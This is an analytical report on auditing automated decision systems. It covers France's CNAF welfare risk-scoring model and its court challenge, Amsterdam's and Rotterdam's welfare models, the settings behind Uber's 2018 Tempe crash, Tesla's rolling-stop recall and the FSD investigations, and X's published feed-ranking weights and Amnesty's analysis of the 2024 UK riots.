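A coefficient is easiest to understand through odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Adding β to the total multiplies the odds by e^β, which statisticians call the odds ratio. A coefficient of 0.89 therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and one of −0.81 multiplies them by about 0.44.

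CNAF later published the odds ratios of the model it had refused to release. It had designed this model in 2018 and used it from late 2019 until January 2026. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* leaves out the constant, so nobody can calculate a household's actual score from it. The following example assumes a score of 5 per cent for a French couple with children who have the reference value on every other variable. It then changes three characteristics and recalculates the score using the published ratios.

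| Household | Odds ratio | Coefficient | Odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting household (assumed) | – | – | 0.053 | 5.0% |
| Lone parent instead of a couple | 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.089 | 8.2% |
| Also a national of a country outside the EU | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.143 | 12.5% |
| Also on minimum income for at least 13 of the past 18 months | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.258 | 20.5% |

The three ratios multiply to 4.9, but the score rises by a factor of only 4.1 because the ratios apply to the odds, not the probability. In its reading note, CNAF treats an odds ratio of 1.6 as making an overpayment 1.6 times as probable. That is nearly right for low scores, but a household at 50 per cent would rise only to 62 per cent.

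The example also shows what La Quadrature du Net calls a double penalty. A recent change in the number of dependent children has an odds ratio of 1.6 for everyone. It would raise a household's score from 1 to 1.6 per cent, but it would raise the score of the lone parent in the table from 20.5 to 29 per cent. Such a change is much more likely to push a household over the threshold for a check if its score is already high. The coefficients don't show where that threshold is, or how many households are near it.

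### What changed between versions

When La Quadrature du Net published its analysis in November 2023, CNAF had been using the 2018 model for about four years. Comparing the versions shows how much about the newer ones could be inferred from the old code. The last column comes from CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), which describes the model CNAF introduced in January 2026.

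| Characteristic | Versions from 2010 and 2014 | 2018 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum income benefit | Raises the score | Raises it (odds ratio 1.8 after 13 months) | Raises it |
| Disability benefit based on quarterly income | Among the strongest factors raising the score | Lowers it (0.5) | Not used |
| Lone parenthood | Acts indirectly, through income and months worked | Raises it directly (1.7) | Not among the household variables |
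| Contact with the agency | Used, including logins and emails | Used, including documents sent online | Excluded |

The old code was a poor guide to individual parameters in later models. La Quadrature du Net's most striking finding concerned disabled people in work, but by 2023 the coefficient for their benefit had apparently changed sign. This assumes that CNAF labelled the row correctly, and its table contains at least one error, since it gives the share of one group with large overpayments as 788 per cent. La Quadrature du Net also suggested that CNAF had avoided a direct variable for single mothers because it was politically risky, but the 2018 model had a direct variable for lone parents, about 80 per cent of whom are women.

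The group's broader prediction held up better. The group argued that any model designed to find overpayments would target poor households whichever variables it used, because benefits for people on low incomes have complicated rules and are the easiest to get wrong. It also warned that CNAF could replace a controversial variable with an acceptable one with much the same effect. The 2026 model leaves out nationality, sex, address and past checks, but receiving minimum income or the in-work supplement still raises the score. This is consistent with the group's argument, though only tests on real households could show whether the overall effect on poor people has changed.

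### CNAF's defence and the court case

CNAF says that the model only helps inspectors decide which files to check, and that a person makes the decision. It also says the model accounted for under 1 per cent of all checks in 2024. That figure is a weak defence, because 92 per cent of the checks were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data, and the model selected 46 per cent of on-site checks, which are the most intrusive.

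CNAF can better defend the quality of its data. It trained its model on 12,000 files that it had selected at random and checked, whereas Rotterdam relied largely on data about people already under suspicion. CNAF also keeps the model fixed for several years, so the results of targeted checks don't feed back into it. In the data for the 2018 model, 26 per cent of households that had been on minimum income for 13 months or more had a large, lasting overpayment, compared with 7 per cent of households that had not received minimum income. CNAF attributes such differences to benefits that it recalculates every quarter from what recipients declare, according to Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*.

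CNAF and its critics largely agree that overpayments are more common among people on these benefits, and on the reasons why. They disagree about whether that justifies checking poor people more often. French anti-discrimination law allows an agency to use characteristics such as disability or economic vulnerability if it has a legitimate aim and its means are necessary and appropriate. An auditor can tell from the coefficients that CNAF treats groups differently, but not whether that treatment meets the legal test.

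The choice of target matters as much as the coefficients. Both the 2018 and the 2026 models are designed to detect overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months. Neither is designed to detect underpayments, although these account for a quarter of the money corrected through checks. CNAF justifies this by saying that about 60 per cent of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with only 10 per cent of underpayments. The €600 threshold has stayed the same, but the share of households that meet the definition has risen from about 11 per cent in the 2018 model's sample to 18 per cent in the newer one. CNAF acknowledges that inflation has widened the group, though changes in the benefit rules may have contributed too.

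In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop CNAF from using the algorithm. The coalition had grown to 25 organisations by January 2026, according to EDRi's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that protects citizens' rights, said in an opinion that a presumption of indirect discrimination seemed to be established (Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*). The coalition also obtained an internal 2025 CNAF study, which it says recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). The coalition expected a public hearing in spring 2026.

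CNAF published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026. Five days later, it filed a brief in which it still defended the secrecy of the current version and did not mention the publication, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court. These positions are hard to reconcile. CNAF could argue that the new model is safer to publish because it ignores logins and other behaviour that a fraudster could easily adjust, but it had originally objected to revealing any of the criteria.

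The new code contains two models, one for the period before France began filling in benefit claimants' income declarations automatically and one for the period since. The score combines them in proportion to time, so if the reform applied to 6 of the past 24 months, the newer model would count for a quarter. The older model stops being used in March 2027.

La Quadrature du Net objects that CNAF has not released the training data. Clubic compares this to publishing a recipe without its ingredients, which is only partly right because anyone with the coefficients can work out exactly what each characteristic adds to a score. But coefficients, like thresholds, don't show how often the model selects women, migrants or disabled people. The 12,000 random files would help measure this if they recorded who belonged to each group.

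### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam's Smart Check used a model to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation. A high score did not lead to automatic rejection, but investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had only 15 inputs, none of which explicitly referred to gender or racial background.

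The city used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that falls between the French formula and Rotterdam's trees. In its basic form it learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the values:

*z* = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

These curves can rise and fall, unlike a regression coefficient, which gives an input a constant effect. For example, an auditor could see on a chart that the effect of age is high at 20, low at 40 and high again at 60. Some versions also add terms for pairs of inputs. Either way, an auditor can trace a high score to the answers that produced it without running the model on thousands of altered profiles.

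Leaving gender out of the inputs does not make the results equal for men and women, just as a shared threshold did not give the imaginary bank's two groups of customers equal error rates. The results can also change over time, even if the parameters stay the same. If a model adds points for a recent change of address, and more of next year's female applicants have recently moved, it will give more women a higher score.

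Developers can try to remove a bias before deployment by reweighting the training data, which gives some past cases more influence on the model. They can repeat this until the model selects each group at a similar rate in the old data, but the rates may not stay similar when different people apply.

In the Rotterdam tests, such results changed with the records and the threshold used. Women were over-represented in the high-risk group when the reporters ran the city's model on real records, but men were slightly more likely to be in that group when they ran the same model on artificial records they had generated to resemble the training data. When the reporters replaced their threshold with an estimate of the one that applied to Rotterdam's actual recipients, the share of altered records of migrant mothers in the high-risk group rose from 26 per cent to nearly 50.

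To find out whether a model is fair in use, an agency has to test it on current cases, including people with low scores. Checking only the people the model selects would reveal its false alarms but not the cases it missed. CNAF already checks 6,000 randomly chosen files a year, which lets it measure both.

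## Driving rules and timing settings at Uber and Tesla

A self-driving car has to respond within seconds to what its sensors detect, whereas a welfare agency can take weeks to check a file that its model selects. The car's settings therefore include delays and limits on braking as well as thresholds. Some of these settings appear in public documents about a fatal crash in 2018 and a recall in 2022. Tesla has since replaced many hand-written driving rules with a trained model, which changes what a regulator can examine.

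### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash.

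Uber's system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that the system assigned based on its class. For example, the goal assigned to a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their movement to predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

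Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The table gives the main entries from the car's records. "Next lane" means the lane to the left of the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | – |
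| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | – |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; one-second delay begins |
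| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the system never predicted that she would cross. Each time the system changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. When it kept one classification long enough to estimate her speed, it assigned her the usual goal for vehicles and bicycles and predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane.

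At one point the NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she wasn't at a crosswalk. In its later analysis, which fits the rules better, the NTSB says the system could recognise pedestrians but did not predict that they would cross there.

### The delay and the limits on braking

Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration could increase, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the system treated the situation as an emergency and began "action suppression". It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

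After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard just to soften the impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little, although it looks like the worst of these settings. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² cap on braking, and a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The Volvo was that far away a little over two seconds before impact, when the system still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. By the time the system detected the emergency, about 22 metres remained. If it had braked to its limits from that moment, the car would still have hit the woman at between 30 and 35 mph, instead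 of 39. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same cap, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

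### What the rules, the logs and the simulations added

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 with different settings.

| Setting | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier positions of an object whose class changes | Discarded | Kept |
| Goal of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | None | May be crossing the road |
| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | None |
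| Response when braking cannot prevent a collision | Alert and gradual slowing | Braking to the permitted maximum |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| Highest test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

An auditor who had read the original rules before the crash could have predicted that an object whose class kept changing would never have a usable history, and that the car would not brake hard once a collision had become unavoidable. But the rules alone would not have shown how often the class would change, which the logs recorded along with the speeds and exact times.

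The logs would have been hard to interpret without the driving rules. They showed that the car detected an obstacle but did not brake hard, which could have been due to a fault in the brakes or the software. The system had reported no faults, however, and its design explained the car's response.

Investigators needed simulations to learn what would have happened with different settings, because neither source contained that information. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber had changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

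Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gives the results some support. In that test, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

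Uber reported that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms. But its tests at the time were run at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so they are weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not any setting, as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators.

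Uber's settings made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, much as the Home Office relies on officers to catch false face matches. An auditor could have seen this in the design, but could not have told from it whether operators were paying attention. Uber had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings. In autumn 2017 it had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

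### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave some cars a function that let them pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop, without stopping. It was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a "rolling stop":

1. The driver has enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
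2. The car is approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car is travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The system detects no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. The system detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. The car has sufficient visibility as it approaches.
7. Every road into the junction has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Drivers enabled the function by choosing the "Assertive" profile rather than "Chill" or "Average", according to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system*.

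The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. Tesla decided to disable it the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the function. The recall was officially voluntary, and NHTSA did not formally rule that the function was unlawful. In its report, Tesla said the defect could increase the risk of collision. Still, the regulator was able to discuss a written rule with the company without waiting for an injury.

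Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that there were "no safety issues" and that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the way was clear (Claims Journal, 2022). The written rule allowed nearly three times that speed. Anyone with the recall report could check his description against the rule, whereas the car might have gone slowly on every test drive.

The rule also made the affected cars easy to identify. Tesla found them from its software records and estimated that 100 per cent had the defect, whether or not their drivers had ever chosen the profile. A software update could then remove the function from all of them.

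But the seven conditions left much of the risk unstated. The recall report doesn't define "relevant" or "sufficient". The fifth condition depended on detection, so a cyclist the cameras missed would not have prevented a rolling stop. A clear rule also didn't ensure that anyone outside Tesla would examine it promptly, since the function had been on the road for almost 15 months before the first meeting.

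### Driving models trained end to end

Uber's system detected an object, classified it, predicted its path and then planned a response, with hand-written rules connecting these stages. A driving model trained end to end instead learns the whole task together, from camera images to steering and braking. It learns from examples of driving, a measure of good driving, or both.

Engineers don't need to write a rule for stop signs if the training examples include enough cars stopping at them. But if many drivers in the examples roll through, the model may learn to do the same, with no "rolling stop" function to switch off. The engineers would have to change the examples and retrain the model, or add a rule that overrides it.

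Tesla has moved FSD to a model of this kind, as X has done with its feed ranking. Tesla's code is private, so outsiders cannot tell how many hand-written rules remain around the model. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the next major version will have a much larger neural network and a closer connection between prediction and control. These changes may improve the driving, but they could also leave investigators fewer separate predictions to read after a crash.

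Drivers can still choose a profile. In October 2025 Tesla introduced one called "Mad Max", which ignores speed limits, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). The name suggests aggressive driving, but a driver can't tell from it how far above the limit the car will go or whether it will treat stop signs differently. The name "Assertive" was just as vague, but in 2022 that profile at least followed a written rule.

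A profile may now be one of the inputs to the trained model. In that case its effect might not be written down anywhere, just as a system prompt doesn't determine what a language model will do. An auditor would have to run the same journeys under each profile and compare the results.

### The investigation of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that broke traffic laws while FSD was engaged. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 vehicles. The 58 incidents reported at the start included 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In most of the incidents, a car ran a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic.

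These reports are allegations of varying quality, and 44 of them came from complaints to the agency. They also can't establish an incident rate without the distance that cars travelled with FSD engaged. The evidence is stronger for a junction in Joppa, Maryland, where several incidents led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix that junction, but NHTSA did not say how. Tesla might have corrected a map, added a local rule or retrained the model, and each of these would affect other junctions very differently.

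The driver is legally responsible for supervising FSD, so the investigation focuses on whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. By December NHTSA had 80 reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, asked for the distance driven with FSD engaged, the software and map versions in each incident, and the timing of any alerts. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the system classified the traffic signals and what it planned to do.

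That timeline would resemble the one from Tempe if Tesla's system produces such classifications and plans in a form people can read. The letter's list of details for each incident doesn't include the driving profile, although the car's logs might record it. The omission is surprising because a profile setting was the first condition for a rolling stop.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. By October 2026, NHTSA had apparently neither closed the investigation nor upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage, and Tesla had not issued a recall over it.

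A separate NHTSA investigation, into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust, has reached that stage. It shows how much regulators depend on a company's own records. The agency believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led the company to report too few crashes, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

The public sees still less, because nearly all of the 55 documents on that investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) raised the same concern about redacted federal crash records. Those records listed FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system,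 as engaged in the three crashes, but they do not establish that either system caused them.

### Whether fewer rules leave less to inspect

The two Tesla cases seem to support the claim that removing hand-written rules leaves less to inspect. The rolling stop could be discussed using its seven written conditions, and Tesla recalled the feature without a known crash. In the red-light case, the regulator started from injuries and had to ask Tesla what its cars had detected.

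However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because Tesla had deliberately programmed the rolling stop, whereas running a red light is presumably a failure. A car with a strict rule against entering on red will still do so if its cameras mistake the light for green, and reading the rule would not have warned anyone of that.

Hand-written rules never described everything these cars did. Uber's rules depended on a classification that kept changing, and Tesla's depended on whether the car had detected a cyclist. Auditors needed logs or tests to find out how well the detection worked. End-to-end training therefore enlarges a part of the system that people already could not read.

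The loss of readable steps between detection and action may matter more. Investigators in Tempe could see that the system had detected an obstacle and predicted the wrong path for it. At least some of the cars in the red-light reports had apparently stopped completely before moving off. In a system with separate detection and planning stages, a log could show whether such a car had classified the light as green, or had classified it correctly as red and gone anyway. The first error calls for better detection and the second for better planning. FSD displays the state of traffic signals to the driver, and according to some complaints the display was wrong. But in a model trained end to end, the displayed state might not have determined the car's movement.

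Crash statistics for supervised FSD measure the car and the driver together, so they don't show how often drivers prevented a violation. According to Tesla figures reported by Teslarati, there is one major collision for every 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one for every 2.1 million miles when people drive Teslas with active safety features. This is some evidence that supervised FSD has fewer severe crashes, although people may use it on easier roads.

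A regulator with a copy of the model could learn much more by running it, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's 500 trees. The regulator could replay a recorded approach to a junction many times, changing only the colour of the traffic light or the driving profile. This would require a realistic simulation as well as the model, because each movement of the car changes what its cameras see next. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the results of Tesla's own tests and simulations and for an explanation of how FSD works, but not for the model.

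A company can also put written limits around a trained model, such as a maximum speed. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, based on four reported incidents and no crashes. The agency opened its review on 9 October 2026 and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. These cars have no driver to choose a profile, so Tesla's system alone determines the speed. If Tesla has set a maximum speed for school zones, NHTSA could check that number in the configuration, but it would still have to test whether the cars recognise school zones.

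## The engagement weights in X's feed ranking

X's feed, like Tesla's driving system, depends on a large trained model, but people still choose its ranking weights. The company published them in March 2023, when X was still Twitter, and again in August 2026. Outsiders have used them to explain which posts go viral and what part X played in the 2024 riots in the UK, but some of these explanations are based on a misreading of the ranking formula.

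### From predictions to a score

When someone opens the default "For You" feed, X gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A neural network estimates the probability that this viewer will like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. X multiplies each probability by a ranking weight and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

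Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is that action's weight. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed, apart from some later adjustments. Actions that suggest the viewer doesn't want the post, such as reporting it, have negative weights.

X has replaced the prediction model since the first release but kept the weighted sum. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes a 2023 network that used several thousand features of the viewer, the author and the post. Its successor, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and relies heavily on the viewer's recent behaviour.

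Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts. If X doubled all of them, every score would double and the order would stay the same. A weight of 5 therefore means little without the other weights in the same list for comparison.

### The weights of 2023 and 2026

The 2023 values below come from Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X's feed and the riots. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports the 2026 values from the configuration file that X released on 13 August. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing firm Foreground Digital, lists the same numbers. A dash means the published list has no separate entry for the action.

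| Predicted action | March 2023 release | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote the post | – | 5 |
| Send it by direct message | – | 5 |
| Share it by copying the link | – | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Visit the author's profile | 12, if the viewer then likes or replies | 0 |
| Open the conversation, then like or reply | 11 | – |
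| Mark "not interested" | −74, jointly with mute and block | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | See above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | See above | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

For the same predicted probability, a reply now counts 10 times as much as a like, down from 27 times. The weight on reports has also fallen, from 738 times the weight of a like to 468 times.

Nobody outside X can tell when these changes happened. X published the formula in its January 2026 release but withheld the weights. Foreground Digital says the May release also showed how the system was built but not its settings.

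Even the 2023 list may not match the weights Twitter was using. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online tool that applies the formula, explains that the main code gave each weight a default of 0 and allowed values from −10,000 to 10,000. The well-known numbers came from a separate repository for training the models. An auditor who took the defaults literally would have concluded that every post scored zero. The company could also change the weights without deploying new code, so an auditor could not rule out a change by checking the repository.

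The August 2026 release is better evidence because X presents its configuration as the one in use, though that file can also go out of date.

### Two posts under both sets of weights

Suppose a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A, a 1 per cent chance of replying to it and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it. For post B, which is more contentious, the same viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking, a 3 per cent chance of replying and a 0.04 per cent chance of reporting. If we ignore all other actions, the scores are as follows.

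| Contribution to the score | A, 2023 | B, 2023 | A, 2026 | B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 0.135 | 0.405 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Report | −0.018 | −0.148 | −0.012 | −0.094 |
| **Total** | **0.167** | **0.282** | **0.088** | **0.081** |

The 2023 weights put B well ahead, and the 2026 weights put A slightly ahead. The lower reply weight causes the reversal. If X had cut only that weight, A would have led by 0.082 to 0.027. Cutting only the penalty for reports would have helped B, which would have led by 0.336 to 0.173.

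With the other 2026 weights unchanged, B ranks above A once the reply weight exceeds about 5.35, so a setting slightly above the published 5 would restore the old order for this viewer. A viewer with different probabilities might see B first under both sets of weights.

### Adjustments around the sum

The weights alone don't determine the order of the two posts, because X's code makes further changes. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced the August code with AI help, describes several. It is a weak source, but its main numbers match Antipov's and Foreground Digital's.

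If the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20. This would raise B's score from 0.081 to 0.531. The bonus applies only to the reply term, so it adds little to the score of a post that the viewer is unlikely to answer.

The factor of 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow can also change the order. If the viewer followed B's author but not A's, A's score would fall to 0.066 and B would appear first. According to JOPR, the same discount applies to replies and reposts by followed accounts, which one would not expect from the name "out-of-network factor" alone.

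X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. The configuration contains a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, and JOPR gives the multipliers as 1, 0.625, 0.4375 and 0.34. These values fit the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^*k*, where *k* is the number of the author's posts already counted. Under this rule, the decay applies only to the part above the floor. An auditor who had only the two settings might calculate 1, 0.5 and 0.25 instead, so calculating the penalty also requires the code.

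The ranking may also move one eligible post up towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 views. A final step spreads out similar posts. These rules make it hard to predict a post's position from its weighted sum, even for someone who knows all the probabilities.

### Reports, likes and the number 468

Within a day of the release, people were claiming that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5). Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post."

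In the formula, each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will act, whereas the claim treats the weights as points that X adds or subtracts when somebody acts. The number of likes or reports a post already has does not appear in the sum. X added an explanation of this to the code on 14 August. According to Antipov, it says that a report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so the report weight has to be large to affect the score.

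If that ratio is right, the arithmetic supports X. A like probability of 2 per cent adds 0.01 to the score, while a report probability a thousand times lower, 0.002 per cent, subtracts 0.0047. For a typical post, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Post B is unusual because its report probability is only 125 times lower than its like probability, and the report term cancels more than half of what the likes and replies contribute.

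Real reports can still affect ranking indirectly, by changing what the model predicts for later viewers, mainly people who behave like those who reported the post. X says that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. This should limit organised campaigns in which people open a link from a group chat and report the post. JOPR cautions that mass reports might still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

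The weight of 20 for copied links can cause the same confusion. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) calls "40 times a Like" useful shorthand but warns that it isn't an exchange rate. According to Foreground Digital, a comment in X's code explains that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people do it. Suppose viewers like one post in 50 and copy the link of one in 5,000. Likes, with a weight of 0.5, then add 0.01 to the average score, and copied links add only 0.004. Nobody can tell from the weight alone how much of it reflects rarity and how much reflects X's preference.

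This mistake is evidently easy to make. Foreground Digital clearly corrects it, then repeats it a few paragraphs later by writing that one report or mute "outweighs a big pile of likes".

CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, put the weight of a reply at 27 times that of a repost. On the 2023 list in the table, a reply is worth 27 likes but 13.5 reposts. CSMaP's figure may have been accurate at the time, because it relied on a reading from 31 March 2023, the day of the release, and Twitter soon replaced the file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter's engineers described the first set of weights as a legacy of the company's previous management.

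The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* also notes the early revision and that platforms tend to adjust such weights frequently. A weight quoted without a date is therefore hard to check, even when its source file is undisputed.

### Amnesty's analysis of the 2024 riots

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England. False claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread on X and other platforms, and riots followed in several towns and cities. A year later, Amnesty argued that X's recommendation system was central to spreading the claims.

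Amnesty had no access to the live system, so it worked from the code released in March 2023. It reasoned that the feed would show divisive posts to more people because they provoke many replies and the weights strongly favour posts that start conversations. Apart from separate filters for prohibited content, it found no step in the ranking that assessed whether a post was false or harmful. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by about four for their followers and about two for other people. Prominent accounts that spread anti-Muslim posts had paid subscriptions.

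Amnesty also reported that posts by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson received over 580 million views in the two weeks after the murders. It examined 292 of his posts from six days in August and found that 15 per cent had passed a million views, although he had about 900,000 followers.

The biggest weakness is that the code was 16 months old when the riots began. Twitter had revised the weights soon after releasing them and could do so again without publishing anything. Bekavac and Mayer later found that X's 2025 product no longer used 36 of the references to parameters in the 2023 code. Some of them may still have been in use during the riots, but the code can't show which.

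Amnesty acknowledges most of this in its section on limitations. It calls the code a snapshot and accepts that nobody can use it to fully reconstruct how X ranked posts during the riots. Amnesty asked X whether the system had changed and received no reply. Its summary is much less cautious and presents the technical assessment as revealing X's central role.

Even if X had kept every weight, Amnesty would also have needed the model's predictions, because the weights favour an inflammatory post only if the model predicts enough replies and few enough reports. Under the 2023 weights, a 3 per cent chance of a reply adds 0.405 to a post's score. A 0.11 per cent chance of a report, or about one in 900, would cancel that.

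The weight of −369 multiplies the predicted probability that a user will report a post, so it can lower the post's score before anybody has reported it. Amnesty overlooks this when it argues that the penalty depends on users and usually takes effect only after a harmful post has gone viral. Amnesty may still be right about what happened, because the model could easily give a new rumour too low a probability of being reported, but that would be a problem with the predictions rather than the weight.

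Amnesty also writes that any reply, quote or like from Elon Musk, X's owner, triggers a high-weight signal. But the published weights apply to the viewer's expected actions and don't give one person's like more value than another's. A post that Musk has replied to might spread faster because the system shows it to his followers or because his involvement changes the predictions. Amnesty would need other parts of the code, or records from the time, to show either.

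The view counts are stronger evidence that posts reached many people beyond an account's followers, but they don't distinguish the effect of ranking from other causes. Amnesty itself says that heightened interest during a crisis and resharing by users may have contributed. Musk's repost of a video about an alleged "Muslim patrol" had 68 million views by July 2025, but he has over 220 million followers, so a large audience could have seen it without X recommending it to people who don't follow him.

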